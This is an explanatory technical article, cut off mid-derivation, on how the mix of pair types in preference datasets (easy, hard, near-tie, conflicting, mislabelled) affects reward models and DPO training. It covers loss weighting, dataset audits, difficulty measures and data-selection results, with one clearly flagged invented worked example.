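# How the mix of pair types in a preference dataset shapes the trained model

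## What a preference dataset teaches a model

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label that records which response is better. Developers use these datasets late in a language model's training, after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a set of good answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT data contains only examples of what to write, while preference data also contains examples of what to write less often. Most people also find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The labels come from people or, increasingly, from another language model.

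Developers use a preference dataset to train a language model in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to score responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. DPO has many variants, but Lambert (2026) judges in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the choice among them matters far less than the starting model and the data. Two datasets of the same size can differ greatly in how many comparisons are obvious, how many have no clearly better response, how many contradict each other, and which subjects they cover.

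### One pair and two losses

Lambert describes a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt response tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run, and advises choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. If an annotator prefers the warmer response, it is labelled *chosen* and the blunt one *rejected*. The prompt and the two labelled responses form one preference pair.

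The label does not record how much better the warmer response is, or why. The annotator may have liked its tone, its advice, or just its length, since it is also the longer response. This pair alone fits all three explanations, and only the rest of the dataset can narrow them down.

To learn from such labels, a training method needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

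$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, $r(x,A)$ is the score of $A$ as a response to $x$, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its argument, the difference between the two scores, is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means a 50 per cent chance that the judge prefers $A$, a gap of 2 means 88 per cent, and a gap of 4 means 98 per cent. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

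A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. The developer adjusts its parameters $\theta$ so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry rule. That amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair with a gap of 2 costs 0.13, a pair with no gap 0.69, and a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round by 2 costs 2.13.

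DPO gets its scores from somewhere else. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The best possible model for that goal has a known form. It multiplies the reference probability of each response $y$ by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

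$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap. What remains is the implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log of the response's probability under the trained model, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the reference model. The constant $\beta$, often about 0.1, sets how tightly the method ties the model to the reference. Call the ratio of trained to reference probability $\rho_c$ for the chosen response and $\rho_r$ for the rejected one. Putting the two implicit rewards into the same loss as before gives the DPO loss:

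$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \rho_c - \beta \ln \rho_r\big)$$

The two methods fit the same statistical model to the same labels, so most of what follows holds for both. One difference is that the DPO loss concerns probabilities relative to the reference model, and a pair can be "correct" in that sense while the trained model still favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as probable as the chosen one, and training cuts that to 20 times. The implicit reward gap is now positive, but the model will still write the rejected response far more often. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, add that both responses may lose probability even as the ratio between them improves. Lambert reports that this often happens in practice, with the rejected response's probability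 falling further.

### Kinds of pairs

An *easy pair* has a large reward gap in favour of the chosen response. For example, the prompt asks for the capital of Peru, the chosen response names Lima, and the rejected response describes llamas. Such pairs carry mostly coarse information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach refusals or formatting but not subtle truthfulness.

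A *hard pair* is one with a small or negative reward gap according to a given model. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a Go function that returns the largest prime factor of a non-prime number `n`. The two programs differ by one letter. The chosen one checks whether each divisor `j` is prime, while the rejected one checks whether `n` is prime, so it always returns 1. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss got this pair wrong. A bigger model might easily get it right, so a figure for the share of hard pairs means little unless it names the model used. Developers also measure difficulty in several ways, which need not agree.

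A *near-tie* is a pair whose two responses are about equally good according to the people or models judging them, such as two accurate summaries of a news story, one opening with the date and the other with the place. Near-ties and hard pairs are easy to confuse because a model may give both a gap near zero. The prime-factor pair is a hard pair rather than a near-tie, because anyone who runs the two programs can tell which one works.

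*Conflicting pairs* carry labels that contradict each other on the same or similar comparisons. Lambert compares a one-sentence answer about sleeping better with a long plan that has headings and bullet points. If one annotator prefers the sentence, another prefers the plan, and the dataset includes both judgements, those pairs conflict. One annotator may have clicked the wrong button, or the two may want different things from a chatbot. Pairwise labels are poorly suited to telling these causes apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that such labels cannot reveal the mix of annotator types behind a finite dataset. Identifying that mix requires rankings of three or more responses.

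*Duplicates* can mean exact repeats of a pair or different pairs that share a prompt or a response. An exact repeat adds no new information but doubles the pair's share of the dataset, with some risk of overfitting. Pairs that share a prompt or a response arise almost automatically when an annotator ranks several answers to one prompt and the developer splits the ranking into pairs. A ranking of four answers produces six pairs, all with the same prompt, and each answer appears in three of them.

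A *rare pair* is of a kind that makes up only a small part of the dataset, such as one about Welsh inheritance law among tens of thousands of programming prompts. Rarity depends on the surrounding data, so the same pair would not be rare in a legal dataset. The categories overlap. A rare pair can also be hard, and a conflicting pair is often a near-tie on which two annotators guessed differently.

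### Why share is not influence

Because of how the loss function works, hard pairs that make up 10 per cent of a dataset can account for more or less than 10 per cent of what the model learns.

Training proceeds in small steps, each of which moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. Write $m$ for a pair's current reward gap under the model in training. The pair's contribution to a step is

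$$-\nabla_\theta L = \sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The first factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected response winning. The second factor, $\nabla_\theta m$, is the direction of parameter change that widens the gap fastest.

| Current gap *m* | Model's probability for the labelled winner | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
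| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Misranked pairs influence training most, and a pair's influence shrinks as the model learns it. If 90 per cent of the pairs in a dataset have reached a gap of 4 and the other 10 per cent are at −2, the smaller group supplies more than four fifths of the total weight. Adding another thousand learned pairs would dilute the next training step but otherwise hardly change it.

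At the first step of DPO, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5, however hard it is. As training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' implicit rewards on easy pairs, their weights fall toward zero. This seems to help, since the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight from the update.

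A pair's weight depends only on its label and the current gap between the two scores, so a mislabelled pair is weighted in the same way as a hard one. If a reward model has correctly learned to score working code above broken code, every pair on which an annotator mixed the two up now has a weight near 1, because the model's ranking contradicts the label. As the model learns the general rule better, each pair that contradicts it has a stronger effect on training, whether it is a real exception or a mistake.

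Unimportant pairs can dominate training in the same way. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example from a field where every candidate solution has a known value. In one pair, the better solution leads by 10 points and the model gives it about a 50 per cent chance of winning, so the pair gets a weight of about 0.50. In another, the lead is negligible and the model gives the better solution an 8 per cent chance, so the pair gets a weight of about 0.92. The pair that hardly matters therefore gets the larger correction. The paper corrects this by multiplying each pair's loss by a function of the true gap. With text, nobody knows the true gap, so developers have to rely on ratings or another model's scores.

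The factor $\nabla_\theta m$ also varies between pairs, and it can shrink the updates from hard pairs. Xie and colleagues analysed this factor for reward models. At the final layer, the size of a pair's update equals its weight multiplied by the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. For the rest of the network, the same product gives an upper limit, under a smoothness assumption. When the network represents two responses almost identically, the changes from raising one score and lowering the other nearly cancel out. This happens with the prime-factor pair, so training barely corrects it even though the model misranks it.

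The researchers checked this on RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, and a model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the better one higher, so guessing gives 50%. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, updates grew steadily with the distance between the two responses. Of the four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), Reasoning, where many pairs are a correct program and a version with one small bug, had the shortest distances and the weakest updates.

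They then trained reward models with a corrected loss that divides each pair's contribution by its distance. With Google's small model gemma-2b-it and 80,000 training pairs, the Reasoning score rose from 75.4 to 80.7 and the average over all categories from 72.3 to 73.6. Five repeats on half the data gave a similar 5.2-point gain in Reasoning and no clear change in Safety. This is decent evidence that distance shifts influence between kinds of pairs, though it comes only from reward models of two and three billion parameters. The correction can also do harm when two responses are close because they are near-duplicates, since the model has nothing to learn from such a pair and a weak update is right. The training data contained few of these pairs because curators had already removed those with identical ratings. The researchers warn that the same correction could amplify noise in a messier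 dataset.

### What mixed labels teach

Suppose that a comparison between $A$ and $B$ occurs many times in the dataset, and that a fraction $p$ of the labels favour $A$. With $m$ as the gap in favour of $A$, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -p \ln \sigma(m) - (1-p) \ln \sigma(-m)$$

Its slope with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means $\sigma(m) = p$, or

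$$m^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best-fitting gap depends on $p$, the share of labels that favour $A$. It is 0 at 50 per cent, 0.41 at 60 per cent, 2.20 at 90 per cent and 4.60 at 99 per cent, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Wills and colleagues state the general version for DPO's loss, including the infinite gap at $p = 1$.

If nine of ten labels favour $A$ and one favours $B$, the model settles at a gap of 2.20. At that gap, each of the nine labels for $A$ pulls upwards with weight 0.10, for a total of 0.90, and the one label for $B$ pulls downwards with weight 0.90, so the pulls cancel. The label for $B$ therefore supplies half of the pull, although it is only a tenth of the data.

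In DPO the gap includes the factor $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 2.20 therefore requires the probability of $A$ relative to $B$ to rise by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Over a response of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), this is an average change of only about 12 per cent per token.

In most preference datasets each pair has a single label, so for any pair taken alone $p$ is 1 and no finite gap is large enough. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) objects that the ordinary loss sets the same target, certainty, whether a response is marginally or vastly better. This problem is less severe in practice because a model does not fit each pair alone. If a dataset contains thousands of comparisons between a blunt and a warm response, 70 per cent of them in favour of warmth, a model that detects only the tone will learn a gap of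 0.85 for all of them. The gap depends on the fraction of preferences across all the comparisons that the model treats alike, and this is the most direct way the mix of a dataset shapes the trained model. The effect is limited because a model with enough capacity can learn to tell the pairs apart and memorise each label.

Researchers disagree about how much damage the infinite target does, and the answer may differ between RLHF and DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a response with a true win rate of 80 per cent can easily win every comparison in a small sample, and with three labels it does so about half the time. The DPO solution would then give the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so regularisation towards the reference model would have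 no effect. They argue that RLHF avoids the worst of this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, and that DPO lacks this accidental protection. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, also describe DPO as more sensitive to noisy labels. However, the argument of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concerns where training would end if it ran to completion, and they tested it only on toy problems. Real runs stop earlier, and Lambert notes that developers usually train a reward model for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

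The split of labels on a comparison sets the probability the model is trained to predict, and the comparison's frequency sets how much that target counts. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus an average mismatch between the label fractions in the data and the model's predicted probabilities, with each comparison weighted by its frequency. Frequency therefore affects the final fit only when no set of scores can match every fraction, in which case more frequent comparisons have more influence.

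The second situation arises easily. Suppose people prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $A$ to $C$, each nine times in ten. The order is clear, but no scores fit all three win rates. A 90 per cent win rate corresponds to a score gap of 2.20, and gaps add up, so the first two imply a gap of about 4.4 between $A$ and $C$, or a win rate of 98.8 per cent where the labels show 90. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model does not help. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, the best compromise predicts win rates of 84, 84 and 96 per cent. If the comparison between $A$ and $C$ becomes ten times as common, with the same split of labels, the predictions fall to 76, 76 and 91 per cent. The estimate for $A$ against $B$ therefore drops even though the labels for that pair have not changed.

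### What the usual tests measure

RewardBench tests a reward model's scores. To learn how a language model behaves after preference training, experimenters have to generate text with it, and they often use the same three tests.

AlpacaEval 2 tests a model on 805 everyday requests. A strong language model acts as the judge, comparing each answer with one from a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-4. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. Judges of this kind favour long answers, so a model could raise its win rate by padding its answers. The *length-controlled* win rate uses a statistical correction to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. This rate still reflects one model's judgement of another's style, and the judge may well miss a factual error in a fluent answer.

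IFEval scores do not depend on a judge's taste. The benchmark's roughly 500 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using no commas, and the score is the share of instructions or prompts that the model follows. An answer can therefore pass even if it is otherwise useless.

HumanEval+ consists of 164 short Python programming tasks. The model writes a function for each task, and the test runs it on far more inputs than the original HumanEval, which often passed faulty programs. The strongest models now solve nearly all of the tasks, but the test still separates the small open models that most experiments on preference data use. Each solved task adds only 0.6 points to the score, so a difference of a point or two between two training mixes may be due to chance.

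## Finding out which pairs a dataset contains

The description published with a preference dataset usually gives the number of pairs and the sources of the prompts, but rarely the share of easy pairs, near-ties or wrong labels, because no field in the data records them. Anyone who builds or evaluates a dataset has to find these shares with an audit that combines counting, model scores and a fair amount of reading. Most of this is routine, but deciding which pairs are hard is awkward because researchers have at least four measures of difficulty, and these often conflict.

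### The steps of an audit

The auditor looks for duplicates first, because repeated pairs distort every later count. To find near duplicates as well as exact repeats, the auditor can ignore differences of case, spacing and punctuation, or look for pairs that share most of their short word sequences. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research practicum, adds simple checks for missing fields, odd text lengths, blank responses, and pairs whose two responses are identical. The search for repeats has to compare labels as well as text. Otherwise, when two judgements of the same comparison conflict, one is deleted as a duplicate before the conflict is counted.

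Next, the auditor groups the remaining pairs by prompt, which shows how many separate prompts the dataset has and brings conflicting labels together. The grouping also matters for any measure that needs held-out data. *Natural Language Processing* recommends splitting a dataset by prompt so that closely related pairs can't end up on both sides of the split. Otherwise, the model may already have trained on one of the responses in a held-out pair, and the pair will look easier than it is.

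A reward model then scores both responses in every pair, and the auditor plots the gaps as a histogram, because the average gap can hide wrong labels. A dataset with half its pairs at +4 and half at −2 has the same average as one with every pair at +1, but many of the −2 pairs may be mislabeled, while no label in the second dataset stands out as wrong.

The label check counts the pairs whose chosen response does not score higher than the rejected one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a graded version. With $\Delta$ as the gap in favour of the chosen response, the agreement between model and label is

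$$a = \tanh(\Delta/2) = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1. A gap of 4 gives 0.96, a gap of 0 gives 0, and a gap of −2 gives −0.76. The paper applies the formula to DPO's implicit reward gap, but it works for any score that follows the Bradley–Terry rule. A value near −1 means that the model confidently contradicts the label. It does not reveal which of the two is wrong.

So someone has to read pairs from every part of the histogram, not just the negative end. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints nine pairs from a dataset of about 7,000, three from each of three levels of difficulty for a seven-billion-parameter model. In one of the easiest pairs, the prompt asks for spaces between run-together words. The chosen response adds them, and the rejected one describes giggling and bouncing and explains roof railings. At the middle level, the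 labels were right but the tasks were demanding, such as a sum with a 15-digit number or a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Some labels among the hardest pairs looked wrong. For example, one prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response is the punctuated phrase, and the chosen one goes on to describe the fjords and glaciers.

Last, the auditor tabulates the pairs by subject and by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. The subject table should give counts as well as percentages, since a small percentage of a large dataset can still be many pairs. The length table shows whether a model could fit most of the labels by simply preferring the longer response.

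### Four measures of difficulty

The simplest measure is the annotators' own rating of how strong the preference is. If people or an AI judge gave each response a score $s$, the rating gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{rating}} = s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)$$

This measures how far apart the raters judged the two responses to be in quality, which can differ from how hard the pair is to learn. An annotator with a calculator will give a wrong sum the lowest mark and the right one the highest, even if a small model can't tell them apart. Ratings are also coarse. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset of more than 60,000 prompts with answers from 17 language models. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected responses the same score, so the preference label was arbitrary.

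The choice of cut-off also affects how many pairs remain and the mix of those pairs. In an experiment in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), requiring a gap of at least one point on a scoring rubric left 148,764 pairs, and requiring five points left 1,815. A "teacher" model had written about 30 per cent of the chosen responses at the lower cut-offs and 35 to 38 per cent at the higher ones.

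The second measure takes the scores from an external reward model $R$:

$$\Delta_{\text{ext}} = R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)$$

Measuring the gap between a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses takes little compute and works on any dataset, including those with no ratings. But a small gap may only mean that the reward model is weak on this kind of comparison, as with the two Go programs that differ by one letter. A negative gap may come from a wrong label or from a reward model that has learned different preferences from those in the dataset. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found an example of such a mismatch in preferences in HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The paper's reward model was the best of its size on RewardBench, yet training on the 2,000 HH pairs with the largest gaps produced a slightly worse model than training on 2,000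 random ones.

The DPO implicit reward gap needs no separate reward model, only a language model from before and after some preference training:

$$\Delta_{\text{imp}} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y_c|} \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t})} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y_r|} \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})}$$

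Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before that one. Since every gap is zero before training, Deng and colleagues first trained a three-billion-parameter model on 2,000 random pairs, then used it to measure the gaps across the whole dataset. The formula sums over tokens, so small changes in probability can add up to a big gap in a long response. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) avoids this by correcting its margin for length.

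Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, treat the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps as the most difficult and most useful. They argue that a pair's weight in the DPO update is largest when the gap is zero, but this holds only if no gap is negative, because misranked pairs get even more weight. They rank pairs by signed value, so the pairs they count as hardest are those with the most negative gaps, which is also where wrong labels collect.

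The fourth measure is the order in which a model learns the pairs. Gao and colleagues define the learned step as the first point in training after which the implicit gap of a held-out pair stays above a threshold:

$$\text{LS} = \min\{t_0 : \Delta_{\text{imp}}^{(t)} > 0.4 \text{ for all } t > t_0\}$$

One study followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 training runs, using four models with two to nine billion parameters and ten samples of training data for each. The pairs fell into much the same order of difficulty every time. This is the best evidence that difficulty is partly a property of the pair and not just an accident of one run.

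Measuring the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset. The researchers instead use the validation loss, $-\ln \sigma(\Delta_{\text{imp}})$, from models that did not train on the pair. They split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half, and compute the losses on each half with the model trained on the other. They do this three times and average each pair's three losses. For each of the four models, the average learned step and the average validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.92 or 0.93.

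With a single measuring model, validation loss and the implicit gap rank pairs in the same order of difficulty, so Gao and colleagues' method differs from Qi and colleagues' mainly in the model used. It has the same problem with wrong labels. A rare pair may also get a high loss because the other half of the data contained few pairs like it, as may have happened with the Filipino translation.

Gao and colleagues tested whether hard pairs are mostly errors by reversing the labels of the 40 per cent of pairs with the highest validation loss. Training on the reversed pairs still made the model worse, and the researchers conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause. The test is coarse, because if a third of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would correct that third but make the rest wrong. The result does rule out that nearly all the hard pairs are mislabelled, and it is consistent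 with errors being concentrated among the pairs with the very highest loss.

### How well the measures agree

On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between external and implicit gaps, and many pairs with a large positive gap by one measure had a strongly negative gap by the other. Even two external reward models with similar RewardBench results could differ, with one giving a wide gap to a pair that the other scored as nearly tied. Implicit gaps from models with one and three billion parameters agreed closely, so a small model can stand in for a larger one. But both models belong to the same family (Llama 3.2) and may well make the same errors.

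Gao and colleagues divided their pairs into three levels by validation loss and compared the levels on response length, reward-model gap and the gap between GPT-4's ratings. Harder pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative gaps, but the levels overlapped too much for any of these measures to replace validation loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that rating gaps correlate clearly with both reward-model gaps and validation loss. The two findings can both be true, since a trend over thousands of pairs may still be a poor guide to any one of them. Oddly, the correlation with validation loss is positive, which would mean that pairs with wider rating gaps have higher losses, unless the paper reversed one of the scales. The same paper found that pairs with wider rating gaps tended to have responses closer together in a model's internal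 representation, so similar representations are not a reliable sign of a near-tie.

"Hard" may also be the wrong word for pairs with negative gaps. When Deng and colleagues trained models only on pairs with strongly negative gaps, the loss fell as fast as it did on pairs with strongly positive gaps. The loss levelled off much higher on pairs with gaps near zero. A model can evidently learn reversed preferences quickly when nothing else in the data contradicts them. The same pairs look hard in a mixed dataset because they contradict the majority.

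Some definitions also fix the share of hard pairs in advance. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* counts a pair as hard if its margin is in the lowest quarter of the dataset, so 25 per cent of every dataset is hard. Such a rule can sort the pairs within a dataset, but to compare the share of hard pairs in two datasets, you need a fixed cut-off.

### An audit of five open datasets

Djuhera and colleagues identified the kinds of pairs in five public datasets that developers often use for DPO. TuluDPO and ORPO are general mixtures, and TuluDPO includes much of UltraFeedback. HelpSteer has human ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the researchers made pairs by comparing the responses' average ratings. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the chosen response is a working program with comments, and the rejected one is a copy with bugs added.

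Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, labelled every prompt by task, difficulty and quality. FsfairX, a smaller reward model, scored the responses.

| Dataset | Pairs | Information seeking | Maths | Coding | Chosen response does not score higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 38% | 17% | 12% | 20–30% |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 | 49% | 4% | 13% | about 25% |
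| ORPO | 44,218 | 38% | 29% | 9% | 20–30% |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 | 51% | 3% | 5% | 20–30% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | lower than the other four |

ORPO has the largest share of maths pairs, but TuluDPO has more than three times as many, about 45,600 against 12,800. These figures are uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists TuluDPO as only 5 per cent maths and 49 per cent information seeking, and it does not reconcile the two sets of numbers.

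The labelling model rated most prompts medium or hard, but a hard prompt can belong to an easy pair. For example, a request to prove a theorem is hard, but the pair is easy if the rejected response is plainly off topic. The model also rated more than three quarters of the prompts good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer, where 35 per cent were average or worse, often because they lacked context or left the user's intent unclear.

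The main finding, in the last column of the table, is that a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one in between a fifth and a third of the pairs in four widely used datasets. Some of these pairs must be mislabelled, since models trained without them scored about 0.5 to 1.5 points higher on average across 14 benchmarks. But the percentage isn't an error rate, because the reward model can also misorder pairs that are nearly tied. HelpSteer's score gaps cluster around zero, so a little noise in the scores is enough to put many of its pairs in the wrong order. Djuhera and colleagues note that human judges agreed with UltraFeedback's labels only 59 to 68 per cent of the time, which suggests that it also has many near-ties.

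The lower figure for Code-Preference-Pairs also needs careful interpretation. The researchers suggest that bugs are easy to spot, but they also report many pairs in which the two programs do the same thing and only the chosen one has comments. A reward model can match the label on those pairs by favouring comments, without checking any code.

FsfairX's own training data included UltraFeedback, which should have made it more likely to agree with UltraFeedback's labels. A model that wasn't trained on UltraFeedback might therefore disagree with more than a quarter of them.

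As a check, the researchers scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, from the Skywork family. The histograms had a similar shape, although Skywork's score gaps were more extreme in both directions. This supports the overall picture for those two datasets, but it doesn't show that the two models flagged the same pairs, which matters to anyone who wants to delete or correct individual pairs. The researchers later used the annotations to build a new mixture, UltraMix.

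Estimates for other datasets are even higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of 321,600 pairs in HH are noisy, and finds that noise across datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50 per cent, the point at which labels would be no better than chance. A leading reward model did so badly on HH that a figure like this is a reason to doubt the estimate as well as the dataset.

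### An invented audit of 1,000 pairs

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer has 1,000 preference pairs for a general assistant. Removing 50 exact repeats and 30 near duplicates leaves 920. The developer groups these by prompt and finds 12 comparisons that two annotators labelled in opposite ways. The developer sets these 24 pairs aside and scores the other 896 with a reward model. The chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score is above 1 for 500 pairs, between −1 and 1 for 270, and below −1 for 126. The chosen response does not score higher in 236 pairs, or 26 per cent of those scored.

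The developer reads all 396 pairs with a gap of 1 or less. The label is plainly wrong in 60 of them, and either response would do in 166. The label is right in the other 170, but the reward model did not score the better response clearly higher. The developer also reads 50 of the 500 pairs with larger gaps and finds no wrong labels, though the error rate among those 500 could still be as high as about 6 per cent, or 30 pairs.

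| Type of pair (invented data) | Count |
|---|---|
| Exact repeats | 50 |
| Near duplicates | 30 |
| Conflicting labels on the same comparison | 24 |
| Easy: reward-model gap above 1 | 500 |
| Hard: gap of 1 or less, label right | 170 |
| Near-ties | 166 |
| Wrong labels | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 |

If the developer had counted every disagreement between score and label as a labeling error, they would have estimated 236 wrong labels, about four times the number found by reading the pairs.

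The tables by subject and length show that maths and programming make up 210 of the 896 scored pairs but 95 of the 170 hard ones, so deleting the hard pairs would remove nearly half of the maths and programming pairs. They also show that the chosen response is longer in 400 of the 500 easy pairs, compared with 210 of the other 396, so some of the easy pairs may be easy only because the reward model gives long answers high scores.

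Three pairs from the same invented dataset show how far the measures can diverge. The implicit gap and the loss come from a model not trained on these pairs.

| Pair | Ratings out of 5 (chosen, rejected) | Reward-model gap | Implicit gap | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shortened sentence; the same sentence plus a long explanation | 5, 2 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| A correct product; the same number with one wrong digit | 5, 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
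| Two good summaries, the chosen one with headings | 4, 4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

The first pair is hard by the reward model's scores, which are higher for the longer, rejected response, but very easy by the implicit gap. Length causes both results. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the 20-token chosen response by 0.05 per token and lowered that of the 300-token rejected response by 0.1 per token. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 and −3.0, a gap of 3.1. If the rejected response were also 20 tokens long, the same per-token changes would give a gap of 0.3.

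The second pair is easy for an annotator with a calculator and hard for both models. Annotators consider the third a tie, but it counts as easy in the developer's audit because the reward model scores responses with headings higher. A developer deleting hard pairs would therefore remove the first pair if they sorted by the reward model's scores, but keep it if they sorted by the implicit gap.

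## Choosing between easy and hard pairs

After auditing the dataset for repeats and plainly wrong labels, the developer has to decide whether to train on all the remaining pairs. Some researchers found that dropping the hard pairs improves the model, while others selected mainly hard pairs and got roughly the same results with a tenth of the data as with the full dataset.

### DPO with easy pairs

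Gao and colleagues report the largest gains. They took four open SFT models of seven to nine billion parameters, ranked the pairs by validation loss, and ran DPO on the easiest half of UltraFeedback or the easiest 60 per cent of a cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Every model did better when trained on the easy pairs than on the full dataset, and on UltraFeedback the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 per cent. Shuffled easy pairs worked about as well as sorted ones, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the training order. They also tried mixing random pairs into every batch, so that the model kept seeing easy ones, and raising or lowering the learning rate, but neither change prevented the decline once training reached the hard pairs.

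On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate was 15.1 per cent after ordinary DPO and 27.1 per cent after DPO on the easier half of the pairs. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 18.2 and 24.9 per cent. These gains probably overstate the effect of selection alone. Gao and colleagues took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, and they chose the 50 per cent cut-off after seeing results on the same 805 prompts. Training on the selected pairs also made the models write longer answers, which is why Mistral's raw win rate rose even more, from 12.5 to 28.9 per cent. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers from 1 to 10, selection added only 0.1 points for Mistral and 0.3 for Llama.

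The ranking also uses more compute than it saves, since training the six measuring models takes as much as three full training runs and the ranking saves half of one. A three-billion-parameter model can rank the pairs for a seven-billion-parameter model using less compute, with slightly worse results.

Deng and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to prefer wide gaps. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, so the true gap in a pair is $\langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features and $\omega^*$ is the vector of true weights. Whoever labels the pair perceives this gap with an error $\zeta$ and therefore prefers the better response with probability

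$$\sigma\big(\langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle + \zeta\big)$$

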